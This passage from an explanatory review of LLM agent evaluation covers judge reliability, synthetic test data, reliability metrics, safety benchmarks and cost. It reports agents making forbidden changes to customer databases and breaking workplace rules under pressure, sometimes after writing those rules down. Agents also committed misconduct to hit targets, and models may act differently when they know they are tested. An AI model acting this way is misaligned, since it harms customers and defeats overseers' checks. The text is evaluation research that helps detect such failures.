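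They calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the better model wins 55 percent of the informative prompts, the test needs 617 of them. Because only some prompts are informative, the total rises to 1,012 with o3 Mini and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard-v2.0 has only 750. If the better model wins 60 percent, 251 to 341 prompts are enough. The benchmark can therefore separate models with a clear gap between them, but it is too small for close rivals. A test that also uses the margin of each win lowers the requirement for the 55 percent case to 930 prompts with an average anchor, which is still more than the benchmark has.

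Agreement with the human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchor, depending on the judge. It differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judge when they compared all pairs. A good anchor can't make up for a poor judge. Even with all pairs, agreement was only 0.33 to 0.51, far below the best results in JuStRank. One likely reason is that these 22 models were closer in quality than JuStRank's 63 systems.

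Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise developers to compare all pairs when they have three models or fewer, and to compare a new method with its obvious baseline if it has one. For a full leaderboard, developers should choose a mid-performing model as the anchor and try it on a small sample first. Ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors. The anchor also needs to be updated regularly, because a model that is average today will be weak compared with the next generation.

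### Judging what an agent did

In all these studies, the judges graded text. An agent also changes bookings and accounts, and it can make a wrong change during a polite conversation.

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents through 2,160 customer-service episodes from the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench. A judge based on GPT-4.1-mini read each conversation and its tool calls but did not see the policy or the correct final state. It repeated its verdict 98.2 percent of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 percent of episodes. The judge mostly erred by being too lenient, passing 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed.

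Such leniency shrinks the differences between agents' scores. If the benchmark's scoring is correct, the judge passed 98.5 percent of good episodes and 92.3 percent of bad ones. Even if these rates were the same for every agent, by the formula from the worked example, a real gap of ten points between two agents would shrink to about 0.6 points in the judge's scores.

To find out which scoring was right, two people labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automatic verdict. Im weighted the sample to represent all episodes and found that the benchmark's verdicts on whether the agent had handled the task correctly matched theirs in 82 percent of episodes, compared with 58 percent for the judge's.

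The labellers confirmed 11 episodes with a forbidden write, a change to the database that the agent should not have made. In one case, the policy ruled out a cancellation, but the agent cancelled the reservation anyway. The judge passed all 11. Im then gave several judges the full transcripts, with and without the policy:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
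|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

The simple rule uses no model. It fails an episode if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or made no change when the task called for one. The rule had an advantage on the 11 forbidden writes, where it scored perfectly, because Im counted only unexpected changes among them, and those are what the rule detects. A fairer comparison covers all 53 episodes in which the labellers faulted the agent's decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the task called for a change, but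 the agent made it with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

Eleven forbidden writes are a small sample, and the two labellers were Im and a colleague from the same organisation. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the smaller judges, so newer models may well improve on it. But it wrongly passed about as many episodes as it wrongly failed without the policy, and it failed most of the correct episodes with the policy. Developers therefore need to test the exact combination of model and prompt they plan to use.

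People also found policy compliance difficult to judge. The labellers agreed on it in only 74 percent of episodes, even after discussing the criteria and trying again. None of the four main evaluators was more accurate than simply labelling every episode compliant, which would be right about 69 percent of the time.

Im also had a model check changes before the agent made them, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden writes. In one episode, the checker kept rejecting a legitimate change because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The software had cut the order record off after 800 characters, and the status came at character 950, so a more capable model wouldn't have seen it either.

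### Genie and synthetic test data

Yehudai had worked on the other half of the survey's proposal before the survey appeared. In *Genie: Achieving Human Parity in Content-Grounded Datasets Generation* (2024), he and his co-authors described a method for turning documents into examples for training language models. It has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** The method extracts usable passages from a collection of documents. For an airline, one passage might explain baggage fees.
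2. **Generation.** A language model receives a passage and writes an example for a particular task, such as a question about the fee for a second suitcase and an answer based on the passage.
3. **Filtering.** Automatic checks discard examples that have the wrong format, are of low quality or make claims that the passage doesn't support, such as an invented fee.

The team made datasets for long-form question answering, summarisation and information extraction. Human evaluators found the examples natural and of high quality. Models trained on these examples matched or outperformed models trained on human-written data (ELI5 and ASQA for question answering, CNN/DailyMail for summarisation), and were consistently more faithful to the source text.

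This was good evidence for synthetic training data in 2024, although the comparison on faithfulness gave Genie an advantage. Genie filters its data for faithfulness, while the answers in ELI5 come from Reddit users who weren't writing from a supplied document. Test data also has to meet a higher standard than training data, because a wrong reference answer in a test penalises every system that gets the question right, while a few wrong answers in a large training set may do little harm.

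Naseem, Xu and colleagues, including Yehudai, later generated examples of better and worse answers to teach a model to stick to its sources. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology's page *Asaf Yehudai*, they did this without human annotators or large proprietary models. They measured the improvement using GPT-4 as the judge, so their result depends on its reliability.

*RankJudge* (2026) generates tests for judges. Each test contains two conversations about reference documents, and the generator deliberately makes one conversation worse. The correct verdict is therefore known in advance, and automated checks and a human audit support it. The paper uses these tests to rank 21 judges.

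None of this shows that models can generate agent tasks equally well. A question about baggage fees needs only a passage that supports the answer, but a request to move a flight to Saturday needs a working database with a free seat that day, a policy that permits the change, and a scoring rule that accepts every valid outcome. If the generator gets any of these wrong, a good agent may fail the task.

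The survey describes two attempts to generate such tasks. τ²-Bench uses a program to combine components into tasks with checkable outcomes. IntellAgent generates scenarios from an airline's or shop's policy documents and database structure, and its results correlate highly with those of τ-bench. That correlation is encouraging for ranking agents, but it can't show that each generated task is sound. It also can't show that the tasks catch policy violations, because τ-bench fails to detect some.

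## What evaluation tools measure and what they miss on safety, reliability and cost

Benchmarks compare agents on tasks fixed in advance. A shop that uses an agent for refunds also needs to know how the agent treats the shop's own customers, and whether last week's change to its instructions made it worse. Developers can check this with evaluation frameworks, which are software for monitoring and grading their own agents on their own scenarios, both before release and in daily use. Yehudai and colleagues compare eight of these frameworks, including LangChain's LangSmith and the evaluation service in Google's Vertex AI.

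Most of these frameworks record trajectories and track completion rates and response times. Developers can turn recorded conversations into new test cases and compare two versions of an agent. The scores help developers improve their own agent but are of little use for comparing it with a competitor's, because the developers chose both the tasks and the grading.

### Three levels of grading

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a 90-euro headset. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before any refund, and refunds take five to seven days. The agent finds two recent orders, mistakenly refunds a 40-euro charger without asking for confirmation, and writes, "Your refund is on its way and will arrive tomorrow."

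| Level | What the grader examines | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Final response | The last message | The false promise that the money will arrive tomorrow |
| Single step | Each model output or tool call separately | The wrong order number in the refund call |
| Whole trajectory | The full sequence of steps | The missing request for confirmation |

Grading the final response is fast and cheap, so it suits large-scale monitoring, but it can miss errors. If the agent had given the right delivery time, its message would have looked fine because it doesn't name the refunded item. Grading single steps shows where an error happened, but it can't detect a step the agent left out. Seven of the eight frameworks grade single steps, while only LangSmith, Vertex AI and LangChain's AgentEvals grade whole trajectories.

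These three can compare a trajectory with a reference path written by a developer, such as finding the customer, finding the order, asking for confirmation and issuing the refund. The developer decides how strict the match must be. An agent that looks up the order before the customer fails an exact match but passes one that ignores sequence. This grading is precise and repeatable, but somebody has to write a path for every scenario, and a task often has several good paths. A reference that lists only tool calls would also miss an agent's failure to ask for confirmation, because the agent asks for that in a message.

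An LLM judge without a reference assesses the trajectory for qualities such as coherence and efficiency. It can accept a good route that nobody foresaw, but it can also accept a bad one, as the judge in Im's study did when it passed all 11 forbidden writes.

Yehudai and colleagues argue that current frameworks let developers study one trajectory closely but give them little help in finding out why an agent fails across thousands of runs. Comparing two versions of an agent shows which one did better, but not which step or decision made the difference. They also say that frameworks ignore the cost of evaluation, which mounts when an expensive judge grades every trajectory, and that most have no built-in support for checking safety or policy compliance.

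The last complaint is partly about convenience, because most frameworks accept custom metrics. The shop could write a rule that marks any refund without prior confirmation as a failure. The survey's comparison may also be out of date, because it cites product pages from 2023 to 2025.

### Agentic CLEAR

Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, who also co-wrote the survey, built a tool that addresses the first complaint. *Agentic CLEAR* (2026) describes a method with two stages. In the first, an LLM judge scores and criticises each step of a trajectory and the trajectory as a whole. It also writes a checklist from the task description and checks whether the agent met each item.

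The second stage groups these criticisms into recurring issues for the whole system and for each component, using an earlier tool that Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) presented in *CLEAR*. It links every issue to the steps or trajectories where it appeared. The shop's developer might see "refunds the wrong item when a customer has several orders", with a list of the conversations where this happened.

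The team applied the method to 1,129 trajectories from four benchmarks: AppWorld, GAIA, a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and the airline tasks of τ-bench. (The last appears as τ²-Bench in the paper's text but as τ-bench in its data table.) The trajectories covered seven combinations of benchmark, agent and model. GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b served as judges.

Some faults, such as repeated tool calls, poor recovery from errors and unfinished work, appeared on every benchmark. The judges also found faults specific to particular benchmarks, even though the team gave them no benchmark-specific instructions. On GAIA, agents often failed to check a claim against a second source, and on the airline tasks they chose payment methods without authorisation. Analysing individual components was more useful for repairs. In one AppWorld agent, invented functions came mainly from the planning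 components, so a developer would know to start fixing those.

To check the results, the team compared the tool's issues with 12 categories of error that people had already labelled on 117 GAIA trajectories. They calculated F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the tool finds more real errors and gives fewer false alarms. With GPT-5 as judge and partial matches included, the average F1 across categories was 0.46, compared with 0.20 for always predicting the four most common categories. When the team pooled all the labels, which gave common errors more weight, the tool scored 0.50 and the simple guess 0.46. The tool's main advantage was therefore in covering rarer kinds of error. "Moderate" would describe the agreement with human labels more accurately than "strong", the word used in the paper's abstract.

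The team also tested whether the judges' scores predicted success, using AUC, the chance that a random successful trajectory scores higher than a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5's score for the whole trajectory had an AUC of 0.89 on AppWorld, 0.80 on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.72 to 0.85 on GAIA. On the airline tasks its AUC was only 0.55, and no other method exceeded 0.62.

The checklists help explain the weak airline result. The judge writes them from the customer's request without seeing what the policy requires. In many of these tasks, the agent should refuse, but the checklist rewards it for doing what the customer asked. A shop with strict refund rules would have the same problem unless it gave the judge its policy, and it would still need to test the judge.

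Agentic CLEAR therefore makes recurring faults easier to find, but it doesn't establish their causes. Neither validation test measured whether fixing a reported issue makes the agent succeed more often. The method also adds to the cost of evaluation, the second problem raised in the survey. A full analysis of a trajectory with 20 model calls needs at least 23 judgements, one for each call and three for the trajectory, before grouping begins.

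### Reliability and pass^k

All of these tools can report an average success rate, but that doesn't show how reliably an agent can repeat a success on the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure this reliability. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks.

Two agents that each succeed on 80 percent of attempts can differ widely in pass^8, the average chance that an agent solves a task on all eight tries. If the first agent has an 80 percent chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. If the second always solves 80 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 80 percent. A shop could safely give the second agent the kinds of request it always handles and send the others to staff, but the first agent could fail on any request.

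Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which requires only one success in *k* attempts. This makes sense when they can run tests to find the one working program. On pass@8, the first agent scores almost 100 percent and the second still scores 80, so the two measures rank these agents in opposite orders. Pass@k is less suitable for customer service, where more attempts don't help a customer whose first refund went wrong.

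To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task *n* times, counts the *c* successes and calculates what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 for that task is one third.

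In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task, was about 25 percent. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2 percent (0.61^8). GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and failed often or always on others. If evaluators published results for each task, buyers could see which tasks it handled reliably.

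Yehudai and colleagues present pass^k as a measure of robustness. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a competing survey from the software company SAP that uses more precise terms. It uses "consistency" for steady results on the same task, which pass^k measures, and "robustness" only for steady results when the wording or the environment changes. An agent could pass the same refund request eight times and fail when a customer phrases it differently.

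In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both by running 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. These errors are a serious problem for a benchmark that Yehudai and colleagues still recommend.

They measure consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs in which the agent succeeds. The first agent in the example above would score 0.36 and the second would score 1. An agent that always fails would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

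Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers used one harness per benchmark, and the newest models they tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so these results may not hold for other harnesses or later models.

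### Safety and policy compliance

An agent can also be consistent but break the same rule every time. The survey's table of eight benchmarks lists only τ-bench as having safety constraints, although the survey also describes it as overlooking policy violations. Both can be true because τ-bench includes rules but enforces only some of them. Its tools reject certain forbidden actions, such as a payment with a card that isn't in the customer's profile. But an agent that issues a permitted refund without asking for confirmation can still receive a full score, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

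Evaluators can fill this gap without a new benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check full τ-bench trajectories for four kinds of violation, including unauthorised changes and missing identity checks. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. These results depend on the LLM judge, which may have missed some violations.

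Yehudai and colleagues want benchmarks to penalise agents that succeed by forbidden means, such as deleting a company's live database. They also call for tests with adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the agent, and for tests of several agents together, because their interaction may create new risks.

The survey's table supports the claim that the benchmarks developers most often use to compare agents rarely score safety, but it is weak evidence that the field neglects safety. Its eight benchmarks are well-known tests of ability, and it leaves out dedicated safety benchmarks that appear elsewhere in the survey, such as ST-WebAgentBench and SafeArena, both for web agents.

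*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) already had the kind of penalty the survey recommends. Its main score counts a task only if the agent completes it without breaking a policy. The agents completed up to 34 percent of tasks, but fewer than two thirds of those completions followed every policy. All three agents used GPT-4o, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Mohammadi and colleagues give safety much more prominence, making it one of four objectives of evaluation alongside behaviour, capabilities and reliability. They divide it into fairness, harm, and compliance and privacy. They list nine works under harm, including AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions in an agent's data can hijack it, but only three under compliance and privacy. They also say that current research often overlooks companies' needs, such as limiting an agent to the data its user may see. So the two surveys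 agree that evaluators pay too little attention to whether agents follow an organisation's own rules.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 97 workplace scenarios where they can't fully complete the task without breaking a rule. In one, the finance procedure requires two signatures for a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. Nobody is available to approve an exception, so the agent has to stop and report back. A program checks whether the agent changed anything it should have left alone.

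The team tested 12 open models and varied where the rule appeared. They also ran each task with and without pressure to persist, in the form of an instruction to finish and up to six automatic reminders. The table gives the average share of runs in which the models broke the rule:

| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
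| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure broke a rule from a document, the rule had appeared on screen before their first use of a work tool in 98.3 percent of cases. The agent had written the rule down in its reasoning in 87 of a sample of 98 such violations. A benchmark that gives the agent all its rules at the start may therefore make it look safer than it would be in a company whose rules are spread over many documents.

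These rates don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because every scenario forces a conflict. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0 percent of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7 percent. Few broken rules can also mean that an agent did very little, so safety scores need to appear next to completion rates. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, for example, often used no work tool.

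*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) also covers closed models. Its 40 scenarios pressure agents to reach a target, such as recruiting 50 patients for a trial when only 30 are eligible. In the revised results, a panel of LLM judges found serious misconduct in none of Claude Opus 4.7's 80 runs, 21 percent of GPT-5.5's and 63 percent of Grok 4.20's. gpt-oss-120b misbehaved in 36 percent of runs, far below its rate in Unfinished-Bench, so a violation rate means little without a description of the scenarios. Recent models also often recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem missing from the survey's discussion.

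### Cost

The survey's argument about cost comes from *AI Agents That Matter* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024). They tested three elaborate coding agents on 164 short programming problems. The agents debug their programs, reflect on errors or explore alternative solutions. As a simple baseline, they called GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests, and made its output a little more random each time.

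This simple method was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50 percent more, and the third cost over 50 times as much. A developer can therefore raise accuracy by paying for extra attempts, so an accuracy score reported without its cost can't show whether a new design is better. Yehudai and colleagues add that ignoring cost encourages developers to build agents too expensive for practical use.

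The experiment is a narrow basis for a general rule because its problems were short and came with tests that showed the agent when to try again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the study didn't establish the same result for whole software projects. Retrying is even less helpful to a refund agent, which gets no such signal and may already have sent the money. But cost is still worth reporting where retries don't help, because a buyer needs to know the price of an agent.

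Yehudai and colleagues propose tracking tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), fees, running time and overall use of resources. These measures can't replace one another. Running time matters most when a customer is waiting. Token counts don't change when a provider cuts its prices, but the price of a token varies widely between models. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Buyers care about fees, but published fees soon go out of date. If evaluators publish both token counts and fees, buyers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

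Combining cost and accuracy in one ratio can mislead. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that o4-mini scored 27 percent on a test of scientific data analysis and GPT-5 scored 30 percent at about five times the cost. o4-mini has a much higher score per dollar, but neither model is much use to a laboratory that needs 90 percent. The leaderboard, HAL, instead plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. A buyer can then rule out agents below a minimum accuracy or above a maximum price.

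Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that evaluations rarely report costs. HAL reports dollars and tokens, and some newer evaluations go further. For example, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots performance against both dollars per query and time. Cost reporting is still far from universal. The survey's own comparison of benchmarks has no column for cost, and its recommendations give top scores without the cost of achieving them.

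Better tests of reliability will also make evaluation more expensive. HAL's attempts cost about $1.84 each on average. At that price, running each of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks eight times would cost about $740 per agent, compared with $92 for running each task once. Having a judge read every trajectory for policy violations would add to that cost.
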